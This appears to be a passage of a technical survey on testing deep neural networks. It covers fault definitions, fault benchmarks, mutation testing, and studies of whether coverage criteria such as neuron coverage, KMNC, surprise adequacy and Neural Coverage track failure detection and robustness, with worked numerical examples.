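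In June 2026, *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) presented a fuzzer that mutates many images at once and still uses neuron coverage. It gives a mutant 10 points for activating a new neuron and 100 for changing the network's answer, and it prioritizes seeds with more points. On average, half of its mutations follow the network's gradient, as adversarial attacks do.

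On three networks that recognise traffic signs, a version of the fuzzer that mutates one image at a time found 19,229 violations, and the two batch versions found 73,316 and 75,208. All three versions reached 100% neuron coverage. Zhang and Sui acknowledged that neuron coverage does not necessarily correlate with finding violations, and attributed the gain mainly to speed. Once every neuron is covered, no mutant can earn points for coverage, so only violations can add new seeds. Zhang and Sui did not run the fuzzer without coverage feedback, so how much the feedback contributes before that point is unknown.

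Their figures also suggest that the feedback could not have helped much. At its reported speed of 407.3 inputs a second, the slower batch version would generate about 73,300 inputs in three one-minute runs, one for each network. That almost equals the number of violations it found, so nearly every mutant seems to have counted as a violation, probably because the fuzzer kept mutating images that the network already got wrong. All these violations came from fewer than fifty original images.

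## What counts as a fault in a trained network

Zhang and Sui's fuzzer reported more than 70,000 violations from fewer than fifty images. Each violation is a *failure*, a wrong output on a particular input. A *fault* is the defect in data, code, settings or weights that causes failures. The number of failures does not show how many faults there are.

In the ticket program, the factor 0.09 explains every wrong total for a large order, and changing it to 0.9 corrects them all. But a network's wrong answer depends on many weights at once. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs, for example because of a badly chosen setting or unrepresentative training data.

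In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) define a network as faulty if its behaviour is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error during development or training. This definition fits some cases better than others.

Mislabelled training data fit the idea of a fault well. In DeepXplore's experiment with polluted data, 30% of the images of the digit 9 were labelled 1. If such mislabelling happened by accident, a developer could find the wrong labels, correct them and retrain the network. The fault would be in the data rather than in any line of code or single weight.

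A wrong learning rate is harder to judge. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues that changing it by a factor of ten or a hundred affected accuracy by up to 10% to 15%. But there is no specification for the correct rate, so a developer can call one value wrong only after finding a better one. A rate that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point could be a fault or a setting that nobody has improved yet. A developer also can't match particular failures to the rate, because a network retrained at a better rate may misclassify some images that the original got right.

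An adversarial example is a failure if the change to the input is too small to affect the correct answer. It is less clear whether a fault caused the failure. An ordinarily trained network can have 0% robust accuracy without any known mistake in its training. Leaving out adversarial training might count as a human error if the task requires resistance to attacks, but including it would not prevent all such failures. Studies that use successful attacks as a stand-in for faults may therefore be counting failures that no developer could have prevented.

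An answer that differs from the test label may not be a failure if the handwritten digit is ambiguous. Suppose half of all readers take the digit for a 4 and half for a 9. If the test set labels it 4, a network that answers 9 is marked wrong, but no retraining or change of settings could produce an answer that satisfies every reader. The sensible remedy is to accept both answers or drop the image from the test.

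### The faults that developers report

To find out which faults occur in practice, Humbatova and colleagues collected bug reports and code changes from GitHub projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular libraries for building networks. They added posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Most of the GitHub material was about ordinary programming, and 97 of the first 100 items they sampled were irrelevant. After filtering by keyword, they read 1,059 items and found 149 that described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more mentions. They sorted the resulting 375 instances into 92 types and five main classes:

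| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Too many layers, an unsuitable activation function |
| Tensors and inputs | An array of numbers with the wrong shape or format |
| Training | Wrong labels, too little data, a poor learning rate |
| GPU usage | A faulty transfer of data to the graphics processor |
| API | A missing or misplaced call to the library |

Training faults are the largest class, and many of them came from the interviews. Wrong array shapes appeared 21 times in the written sources and five times in the interviews. Wrong labels appeared once in the written sources and 12 times in the interviews, and a shortage of training data appeared 14 times, all in the interviews. People seem to ask for help online more often when a program crashes than when a network performs poorly.

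In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered each of 13 fault categories, out of 15 in the survey, and 95% had encountered problems with training data. Thirteen of the 21 were personal contacts of the researchers, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how common each fault is.

### Benchmarks of real faults

Several teams have published collections of faulty programs and their fixes for testing tools that locate or repair faults. Jahangirova and colleagues audited 490 faults from five such benchmarks and revised their results in October 2026. They excluded 185, including how-to questions and cases where the "faulty" and "fixed" programs were identical. For the rest, they checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the remaining 305 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions.

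A reconstructed fault can differ greatly from the original, as one benchmark entry shows. A developer had asked why a network for predicting toxicity returned zero whenever the right answer was negative. The cause was a ReLU in the last layer, which can't output negative numbers. The benchmark version uses the target values quoted in the question, arranged in eight columns, as training data instead of the original data.

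Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults from five benchmarks, running each faulty and fixed version 20 times. They waived the conditions on training data for one benchmark of array-shape errors, where the data hardly matter. They reproduced 49 faults (54%), and 46 of these behaved the same way in every run. Of those 46, 29 were shape errors, which crash the program. The other four benchmarks supplied 46 of the original 90 faults, of which they reproduced 20, 17 with the same behavior in every run.

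The remaining faults may still be real despite the low rate. Outdated software prevented 19 reproductions. The test for faults that lower performance also required the worst run of the fixed version to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one. A real fault with a small effect would fail this test because results vary randomly between training runs.

### Planting faults in a network

Because reproducible faults are scarce, researchers often plant their own, as in mutation testing of ordinary programs. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines sixteen kinds of edit. Five change the training data by duplicating, mislabelling, removing or reordering examples, or by adding noise to them. Three change the training program by removing a layer, adding one or removing activation functions. The other eight change a network after training, for example by adding noise to its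 weights, swapping two neurons or blocking the output of one.

Silencing the second hidden neuron of the toy network produces a mutant with y = h₁. For a picture with brightness values 0.4 and 0.6, the original network outputs y = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and classifies the picture as a face. The mutant outputs 0.2 and classifies it as a car, so this picture kills the mutant. h₁ is positive for every picture that the original network classifies as a car, so the mutant classifies those pictures the same way, and a test suite consisting only of them would miss the defect.

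A large test set nearly always contains some image that a mutant gets wrong, so Ma and colleagues count classes instead of whole mutants. A test set kills a class if it contains an image of that class that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong. If a set kills three of the ten digits in one mutant and seven in another, its mutation score is 10/20, or 50%.

In their experiments, test sets drawn evenly from all classes scored higher than sets of the same size drawn mostly from one class. This is weak support for the method, since a score that counts classes favours a balanced set. They also stated that the edits were meant to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human mistakes.

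Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, wanted mutants that do resemble human mistakes. They derived 35 kinds of edit from three studies of real faults, including the taxonomy, and implemented 24. They left out faults that crash the program, because any test would reveal them. DeepCrime can mislabel or delete part of the training data, lower the learning rate or change the loss function, and then retrains the network.

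### Detecting a mutant when training is random

Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained with the same code and data can give different outputs for some images. Under DeepMutation's rule, the test set could kill a "mutant" that is just the original network retrained without edits. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies.

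A smaller example with five trainings shows why. The figures are percentages of test images answered correctly:

| Training | Original | Slightly lower learning rate | Some labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mean | 99.0 | 98.98 | 98.6 |

A tester who compared only the second trainings would conclude that the lower learning rate does harm, and one who compared only the third would conclude that it helps. DeepCrime counts a mutant as killed if the difference meets two conditions. It must be statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the edit had no effect. It must also be large enough compared with the variation between trainings, which DeepCrime measures with Cohen's d:

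d = (difference between the means) / (pooled standard deviation)

The threshold is 0.5. For the wrong labels, d is 0.4/0.18, or about 2.2, and a t-test gives p of about 0.008, so the test set kills this mutant. For the lower learning rate, d is about 0.14 and p is about 0.83, so this mutant survives. Under this definition only a whole test set can kill a mutant, whereas in ordinary mutation testing a single failing test is enough.

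Many edits can also be made stronger or weaker, and DeepCrime's mutation score depends on how strong an edit must be for the test set to detect it. Suppose accuracy on the training data can detect deletions of 5% to 99% of the training examples, but the test set detects only deletions of 25% or more. The test set's score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5), or 79%.

### Whether these are mutants at all

In ordinary mutation testing, the engineer edits the program and leaves the tests alone. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argued that many of the edits used for networks change the tests instead. They compared training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes them. In this comparison, the training examples are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer and the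 trained network is the program, so mislabelling training examples changes the tests.

Editing a trained network does change the program, but Panichella and Liem doubted that some edits were realistic, since a training algorithm never suddenly duplicates a layer. Humbatova and colleagues had found no real fault that matched a change to the weights after training. Mutation testing also assumes that programmers write nearly correct programs, but it is unclear what "nearly correct" means for a network, because a perfect score on the training data usually indicates overfitting, and the test data may be an imperfect oracle.

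The objection to editing training data assumes that the data are tests. Ma and colleagues treat them as part of the source from which training produces the network. In their view, the held-out images are the tests, and mislabelling a training example is like mistyping a line of code. DeepCrime mixes the two views. It edits the training data to create mutants, but it also uses accuracy on the training data to decide which mutants a good test set should kill.

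Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite Panichella and Liem and test experimentally whether the images that expose a mutant also expose a real fault. They trained each version five times and recorded how often each image exposed the defect. Suppose three images expose a mutant in 100%, 40% and 0% of trainings and a real fault in 60%, 40% and 100%. Adding the smaller figure for each image gives 1.0. Dividing this by the mutant's total of 1.4 gives a *coupling strength* of 0.71. Dividing it by the sum of the larger figures, 2.4, gives a *similarity* of 0.42.

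Ahmed and colleagues compared DeepCrime's mutants with edits to trained networks on 86 faults. DeepCrime's mutants had the higher typical coupling for 56 faults and the higher typical similarity for 64, with ties counted in DeepCrime's favour, but the median similarity for each kind of DeepCrime edit was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Edits to trained networks, which fit Panichella and Liem's comparison best, thus behave less like real faults than DeepCrime's mutants do. They also take far less computation, because they need no retraining, and *TensorMutation* (2026) aims to learn edits of this kind.

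Benchmark creators may have partly made up some of the 86 "real" faults that were compared with DeepCrime's mutants. Sixty-seven of the 86 came from three of the benchmarks that Jahangirova and colleagues audited, and only 42 of the 142 faults analysed in that audit met all four conditions for realism.

### Bugs in the libraries

Humbatova and colleagues left out bugs in TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch themselves. These libraries are ordinary programs, and differential testing works better on them than on trained networks. CRADLE and later tools run the same network on the same input with different libraries or versions of the same calculation. Because the weights are identical, the outputs should agree except for small rounding differences.

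For the toy network's car picture, the correct output is 0.54 − 0.48 = 0.06. If one library returns 0.06 and another returns 0.54, the second has probably left out a neuron. The tester doesn't need to know whether the picture shows a car, because both libraries should do the same arithmetic. Developers can follow the calculation layer by layer until the results diverge, confirm the bug and correct the code. When DeepXplore finds a disagreement between two networks with different weights, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Comparing libraries, however, misses any bug they all share.

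## Whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults

Nobody can list every fault in a trained network, so researchers who evaluate coverage count wrong answers instead, mostly on adversarial examples. Since 2019, several teams have checked whether test suites with higher coverage produce more of these wrong answers, or whether higher coverage goes with a more robust network. They mostly found weak or inconsistent connections. However, some of their designs made a positive connection hard to find, and a later comparison suggests that neuron coverage mainly tracks the number of different classes in a suite.

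### Errors in cells already covered

KMNC and similar criteria divide a network's behaviour into small cells, such as slices of each neuron's range. Li, Ma and colleagues argued that testers should not expect to find errors by filling the empty cells. In a preliminary experiment, they found adversarial examples throughout the space that such criteria divide up, while the available natural images were very sparse there. A search that aims for adversarial examples would then succeed almost anywhere, so its success would not show that the coverage target had helped.

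The toy network's adversarial example, which adds nothing to neuron coverage at threshold 0, can also leave KMNC unchanged. The two neurons' activations are 0.54 and 0.48 for the original car picture, and 0.48 and 0.54 for the altered one. If each neuron's training range runs from 0 to 2 and k is 10, both pictures put both neurons in the slice from 0.4 to 0.6, so the altered picture covers no new slice.

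Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found the same on real networks. They modified a gradient attack so that it also limited the change in coverage, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. So finding errors does not require new coverage, although new coverage might still help a search that has no access to gradients.

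Inputs that a network classifies correctly can also raise coverage. The DeepGauge experiment added adversarial images to a test suite but didn't test the effect of adding the same number of ordinary images. Chen, Yan and colleagues made that comparison in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started with half of the test images and added either the other half or an equal number of Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples. They repeated the comparison on handwritten digits in a 2023 revision of the study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, with Ming Yan as first author.

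| Suite | KMNC, ResNet-20 (photographs) | KMNC, LeNet-5 (digits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| With 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| With 5,000 adversarial images | 63.8% | 65.9% |

The ordinary images raised KMNC more in both cases, although LeNet-5 classifies almost 99% of such digits correctly.

### A hundred networks compared

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on each set of attacked images, which gave them 100 networks in all. For every network they calculated eight coverage measures, two robustness measures and fifteen measures of the attacks and the retraining. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ and found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

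One of the two robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer. The other, the global Lipschitz constant, bounds how far the output can move for a given change in the input. To calculate it for a simple network, one adds up the absolute values of the weights coming into each neuron, takes the largest sum in each layer and multiplies these sums together. In the toy network, the hidden layer's largest sum is 2 + 1 = 3 and the output layer's is 1 + 1 = 2, so the constant is 6. Changing each pixel by at most 0.02 can therefore move y by at most 0.12, which is how far the adversarial example in the first section moved it.

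Like neuron coverage at thresholds above 0, this measure depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron. Rescaling the second hidden neuron by ten, as in the earlier example, changes the two sums to 30 and 1.1 and raises the constant from 6 to 33, but doesn't change the network's answers. A low correlation between two measures that both depend on arbitrary scales is weak evidence about testing. The CLEVER score doesn't have this problem because it concerns only input changes that alter the answer.

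The comparison across networks also doesn't directly answer a tester's question, because coverage depends on the network's design as well as on the suite, and a suite can make a network more robust only if someone retrains the network on it. Dong and colleagues therefore also compared the gains in coverage and robustness after retraining. They concluded overall that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness.

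### Pushing coverage up during an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a goal for generating inputs. They used two attacks: Carlini-Wagner, which looks for a small change that fools the network, and PGD (projected gradient descent), which follows the gradient in several steps while keeping every pixel change below a limit. To each they added a term for coverage. In the Carlini-Wagner version, the attack minimises

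α · L + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ D(activations of layer l, uniform)

Here L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, δ is the change to the image and α is a constant. D measures how unevenly activity is spread across a layer's neurons, and is zero when all are equally active. A larger weight λ pushes the attack to activate neurons that would otherwise be inactive.

With λ between 0 and 100,000, they generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks that classify digits, classify CIFAR-10 photographs or steer cars. They then correlated coverage with three properties of a suite, calculating 64 correlations for each property:

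| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations (0.7 or more) | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of the predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

The abstract of their paper concludes that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected, but the introduction describes the result as a lack of correlation, which fits the numbers better. At a threshold of 0.2, the correlation with attack success averaged 0.09 for Carlini-Wagner and −0.08 for PGD. Eight of the 64 correlations are missing, all for Carlini-Wagner on two networks, perhaps because the attack succeeded equally often in every suite.

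The design may also have produced part of the negative correlation. The attack has to satisfy the coverage term too, so a larger λ makes it harder to fool the network. The average success rate was 65% without the term, 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. Suppose two suites generated without the term have coverage of 20% and 24%, and the attack succeeds on 65% of the images in each. Two more, generated with a large λ, have coverage of 30% and 34%, and the attack succeeds on 35% of the images in each. Success doesn't vary with coverage within either pair, but across all four suites higher coverage goes with lower success, because λ affects both.

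Separating the two effects would require comparing suites generated with the same λ and the same limit on pixel changes. Without that comparison, the experiment is good evidence against adding this coverage term to an attack, but weaker evidence about whether coverage is a useful measure of a finished suite. DeepXplore likewise found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined test suites made with DeepXplore and DeepTest. Across both sets, only one correlation was strong enough to support coverage, the one with evenness at a threshold of 0.5 for DeepTest's suites. The DeepTest result is useful because DeepTest uses coverage to choose which altered images to keep and does not trade it off against an attack.

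#### Natural images and even predictions

They measured naturalness with two scores designed for image generators. The Inception Score is high if a reference network recognises each image clearly and the set contains many kinds of object. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the reference network's internal features for the altered and original images, and a lower distance means a closer match. They show one suite with 29% coverage and a distance of 0.10, and another with 33% coverage, a distance of 2.96 and visibly noisier images. The coverage term may explain the difference, since it rewards unusual activations and noise easily produces them.

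Evenness is highest when the network's answers are spread equally over all classes. It overlaps with attack success, so counting both properties partly counts the same result twice. Each suite started with the same number of images from every class, so if an attack fails completely on an accurate network, the answers stay almost perfectly even. An attack that fools the network will often make them less even. For the ten-layer digit network under Carlini-Wagner, the correlations of coverage with success at the four thresholds were −0.67, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.04. The correlations with evenness were 0.77, −0.70, −0.76 and −0.02, almost the same numbers with the signs reversed.

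A separate experiment shows more clearly how coverage can favour one class. The researchers took 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as 8. Ordinary images of 8s activate more neurons than those of most other digits, so making images resemble an 8 is an easy way to gain coverage. (The paper gives this suite an evenness score of 0.26, which must be a mistake. With 45% of the answers in one of ten classes, the score can't be lower than 0.30.)

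#### The choice of threshold

In the ten-layer network, with the same suites and the same attack, coverage correlated negatively with success at threshold 0 and positively at 0.2. A researcher who had tried only one threshold could have reported either result. The threshold also changed the effect of the coverage term, which in one driving network raised coverage by 10% on average at threshold 0 but lowered it by 16% at 0.75.

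Yan and colleagues found a similar inconsistency when they compared coverage measures with one another. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.1 had a correlation of −0.26 with neuron coverage at 0.9. Although both measures use the same formula, inputs that ranked higher on one tended slightly to rank lower on the other.

### Retraining on images that add coverage

In ordinary software, a new test can expose a bug, and fixing the bug improves the program. Yan and colleagues looked for a similar improvement in eight image classifiers. They added altered images to each network's training data in ten rounds of 250, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the network on each enlarged set. They then attacked the retrained networks and took eleven measurements, including how often the attacks succeeded, the confidence scores of the wrong answers and how visible the changes to the images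 had to be.

None of the measurements improved steadily as coverage rose, but random differences between training runs can cause a dip even when the trend is upward. The correlations are better evidence, and none was stronger than 0.4 in either direction.

Yan and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, the fuzzer that uses coverage feedback, with PGD. Each tool generated 1,000 images per network. The networks misclassified 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's images and 89% to 100% of PGD's, and PGD's rate was higher on seven of the eight networks. PGD's largest pixel changes were also 3 to 100 times smaller. The comparison of pixel changes is unfair to DeepHunter, as Yan and colleagues partly acknowledged. Shifting a white digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, the largest possible change, but leaves the digit readable.

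DeepHunter's lower success rate shows that a developer who has access to the weights and only wants wrong answers can get them more efficiently without coverage. Coverage feedback could still be useful, because PGD's advantage may come from using the network's gradient, while DeepHunter relies on random alterations.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study and added satellite images, a larger network and a second gradient attack. They confirmed that the quality measurements did not rise steadily with coverage and that gradient attacks caused more errors than DeepHunter (p < 0.001).

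Their most useful addition was a comparison that isolates the effect of coverage. They divided DeepHunter's misclassified images into those that added coverage and those that didn't, then retrained networks on one group or the other. If coverage identifies the more valuable failures, retraining on the first group should produce better networks. The difference was statistically insignificant on all eleven measurements, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they agree with the person-detection experiment described earlier, where a coverage condition made no clear difference to retraining.

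The replication also cast doubt on one of the original explanations. In the first study, training on PGD's images gave little or no protection against DeepHunter's images, and vice versa. Yan and colleagues suggested that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while PGD only adjusts pixel values. To test this, Yang and colleagues built one version of DeepHunter that only adjusted pixel values and another that only applied transformations such as rotation and blurring. Training on gradient attacks protected no better against the pixel-only version than against the other. Gradient attacks and DeepHunter seem to find different failures even when they make similar changes, which is a reason to keep tools like DeepHunter, whether or not coverage guides them.

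### Suites of equal size

Inozemtseva and Holmes had shown that, for Java programs, much of the apparent benefit of coverage can come from the size of the test suite. Chen and colleagues applied their remedy, comparing suites of the same size, to neural networks. They built suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs for nine combinations of network and data set, including two large ImageNet classifiers. Each suite mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and they built 500 suites for each size and attack.

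If coverage helps to detect failures, it should rise with the share of adversarial inputs, but it rarely did. KMNC's correlation with that share was above 0.4 in about 3% of cases and negative in 45%. Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts activations above a neuron's training range, did best among the neuron-based criteria, but its correlation exceeded 0.4 in only 17% of cases. When all the suites in a comparison were the same size, that size made little difference.

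*Surprise coverage* did better. It scores each input by how far its activations lie from those seen on training data, divides the range of scores into slices and measures the share of slices that the test suite reaches. The likelihood-based version had correlations above 0.4 for five of the nine combinations, but on the two ImageNet networks the correlations were only between −0.04 and 0.19.

The result also depended on the highest score the slices covered. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.71 when the slices extended to the highest score of any test input. When the slices excluded the top 10% of scores, the correlations fell to between −0.86 and −0.83. Extreme scores could come from real errors or from images so distorted that they no longer belong to the task, and nobody has a reliable rule for where to set the upper limit.

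#### Errors and variety

The 2023 revision separated two properties that the first version had mixed. The researchers built suites of 800 inputs and varied the share of wrong answers from 0% to 70%, first with every class present and then with inputs from only a tenth of the classes. In another experiment, they kept the share of wrong answers at 50% and varied the number of classes. These are the correlations for LeNet-5, where a tenth of the classes means a single digit:

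| Measure | Wrong answers, all digits present | Wrong answers, one digit present | Number of digits present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.05 to 0.22 | 0.72 to 0.85 | 0.99 |
| KMNC | −0.97 to −0.85 | 0.53 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 0.97 | 0.97 to 0.99 | −0.12 to 0.25 |

Neuron coverage correlated almost perfectly with the number of different digits in a suite, and the correlation across all six classifiers in that experiment ranged from 0.65 to 1.00. These figures exaggerate how regular the relationship is, because they use the median coverage for each number of classes and so omit differences between individual suites. Still, the pattern is consistent, and the revised study gives a plausible explanation. When a network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the image tends to activate neurons that usually respond to 8s. This raises coverage in a suite of 3s,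 where the other images have not activated those neurons, but not in a suite with all ten digits, where real 8s already have.

The study concludes that neuron-based and surprise-based measures complement each other, since the first respond to variety and the second to errors. But surprise coverage may have responded to the alteration of the images rather than to the errors. The correct answers in these suites all came from ordinary images, while most of the wrong ones had to come from images altered by attacks, because LeNet-5 gets only about 130 of the 10,000 ordinary test digits wrong and a single suite could need up to 560 wrong answers.

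The other reason is that the results changed a lot between versions. In the first version, KMNC's correlations with the share of adversarial inputs on LeNet-5 were between 0.14 and 0.58. In the revision, its correlations with the share of wrong answers were between −0.97 and −0.85. Adversarial inputs and wrong answers are not quite the same, and the researchers had changed how they built the suites and measured KMNC. But a measure whose correlation can change from moderately positive to strongly negative is a poor basis for judging a test suite.

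### Coverage as a measure of breadth

A defender of neuron coverage can reply that these experiments compare it with the wrong thing, the number of failures. Coverage measures how much of a network's behaviour a suite exercises, and a thorough suite can contain many inputs that the network handles correctly. Suppose one suite of 100 images has 60 failures, all of them 3s that the network mistakes for 8s, and another has 20 failures spread over ten different confusions. A developer would learn more from the second suite about what the network gets wrong, but a coverage measure that scored it higher would correlate poorly with the number of failures.

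This defence fits DeepXplore, which presented coverage as a measure of comprehensiveness, better than DeepGauge, which linked it to detecting defects. It also doesn't justify using coverage as a target for generating tests, because a tool can raise coverage by adding noise or by making every digit look like an 8. Neural Coverage (NLC), a later criterion, is still meant to measure breadth but doesn't count individual neurons.

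No study on either side established how many separate faults caused the wrong answers it counted, and according to the revised study, telling them apart would take a great deal of manual work. An experiment that planted known faults and checked which test suites exposed them would be closer to the studies of ordinary software, where researchers compared coverage with the share of mutants killed.

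The revised study recommends starting with seeds from one class at a time and using neuron-based coverage to generate varied errors, then switching to surprise coverage with seeds from many classes. In a trial on digits, a search guided by neuron coverage found more errors when its 200 seeds came from fewer classes. But the trial did not include a search without coverage guidance, so it doesn't show that coverage was responsible.

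If the seeds have labels, a tester can also count the classes directly, which takes less work and is more reliable than inferring their number from neuron coverage. Neuron coverage would be more useful if it could detect missing variety within a class, such as unusual handwriting or cars photographed at night. The experiments measured variety only by the number of classes, and the researchers left finer measures for future work.

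## Measuring the spread of activations instead of counting neurons

Neuron coverage and KMNC record only which thresholds or slices a test suite reaches. An activation slightly above a neuron's training range counts the same as one a hundred times higher. Two papers propose measures meant to keep this information. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) scores each input by how far its activations lie from those seen in training. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) measures how widely the activations of a whole layer vary.

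### Distance from the training data

Kim and colleagues defined *surprise adequacy* in two ways. The likelihood-based form (LSA) estimates how common similar activations were during training. It places a small bell curve over the activations of each training input and averages the heights of all the curves at the new input's activations. With f(x) for this average,

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Suppose a neuron outputs 1, 2 and 3 on three training images, and the curve centered on each output has a standard deviation of 1. At an output of 2, the heights of the three curves are 0.24, 0.40 and 0.24, which average 0.29, so LSA is 1.2. At an output of 5, the average height is 0.02 and LSA is 3.9.

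The distance-based form (DSA) is for classifiers. It starts from the training input xₐ whose activations are closest to those of x, among those that the network puts in the same class as x. It then finds the training input x_b that is closest to xₐ but belongs to another class:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(xₐ)‖ / ‖a(xₐ) − a(x_b)‖

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network classifies a new picture at (4, 2) as a car. The nearest training car is at (4, 0), which is 2 away from the picture. The training face closest to that car is at (0, 3), which is 5 away from the car, so the picture's DSA is 2/5 = 0.4. A picture at (4, 4) that is also classified as a car, with the same nearest training car, has a DSA of 4/5 = 0.8.

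Images with higher surprise scores were harder for the networks to classify, so a tester can also use the scores to pick individual inputs. Most adversarial examples scored higher than ordinary images, but the result depended on the layer. In the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, Carlini-Wagner images had lower LSA scores than ordinary digits.

Kim and colleagues turned the scores into a coverage criterion, *surprise coverage*, by dividing the range from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal buckets. With U = 10 and five buckets, the LSA scores of 1.2 and 3.9 fall into the first and second buckets, so coverage is 40%. With U = 3, the second score is out of range and coverage drops to 20%.

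The bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being useful. A traffic sign would get a high surprise score from a classifier of animal photographs, and among images altered by DeepTest, those with higher scores tended to be harder for people to recognise. No general rule exists for setting the bound. Kim and colleagues chose it by hand, and their bounds for LSA ranged from 5 for one driving network to 2,000 for the digit classifier. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the choice of bound reversed the correlations.

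They also tested whether a wider range of surprise makes better training data. They retrained networks on 100 altered images, drawn either from the full range of scores or from its lowest quarter, half or three quarters. The wider range helped in some settings but not consistently. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. They highlight one comparison, using DSA, in which accuracy on attacked digits was 27.7% with the full range and 15.6% with the lowest quarter, a relative gain of 77.5%. With LSA, for the same network and attack, the full range did worst of the four.

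### Cells in a learned input space

Another way to avoid counting neurons is to measure the inputs themselves. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl trained a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a few values and the other reconstructs the image from them. They divided the range of each of the d values into k slices and measured the share of the kᵈ possible combinations that a test suite reaches.

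In their example, d is 2 and k is 10, which gives 100 cells. They encoded 45 handwritten digits, which reached 34 of the cells. They had deliberately left out 2s and 6s, and both digits appeared when they turned some of the empty cells back into images. A tester can thus see what kinds of input are missing, which an inactive neuron does not show.

On driving footage, the method selected test suites containing far more failures than random ones, but on digits and small photographs it did not, and suites selected by DSA usually contained more failures.

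The number of cells also grows very quickly with d. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) therefore counts combinations of only three numbers at a time. With five numbers and ten slices each, this leaves 10,000 combinations instead of 100,000 cells. The method also removes inputs unlike the training data before measuring coverage, so noise can't raise the score, and leaves out combinations that realistic inputs would not produce. That makes 100% a meaningful target, and the generator in Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* produces tests that reach it.

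The percentage depends on the number of slices. Dola and colleagues used twenty because no standard test set exceeded 80% with that number, which left room to compare test generators. Replacing the tested network's weights with random numbers doesn't change the score, because the calculation doesn't use that network. The score measures how varied the inputs are, so a tester who wants to know how a particular network responds to them needs a different measure.

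### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues returned to the activations, but treated a layer as the basic unit instead of a neuron. They argued that a coverage criterion should meet eight requirements:

1. It describes the continuous output of each neuron precisely.
2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It analyses how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to how densely those outputs cluster.
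5. It can use knowledge from the training data.
6. Computers can calculate it with fast matrix operations.
7. Adding a test takes little extra computation.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

They judged that none of twelve earlier criteria met all eight requirements on their list. They drew up the list to motivate a new criterion, so this result is better evidence of what they were aiming for than that the earlier criteria are worse.

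Their criterion, *Neural Coverage* (NLC), uses the *covariance matrix* of each layer. The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each neuron's output, the average squared distance from its mean. The other entries hold the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. NLC adds up the absolute values of all entries, divides by the square of the number of neurons m in the layer, and sums over the layers l:

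NLC = Σₗ (1 / mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

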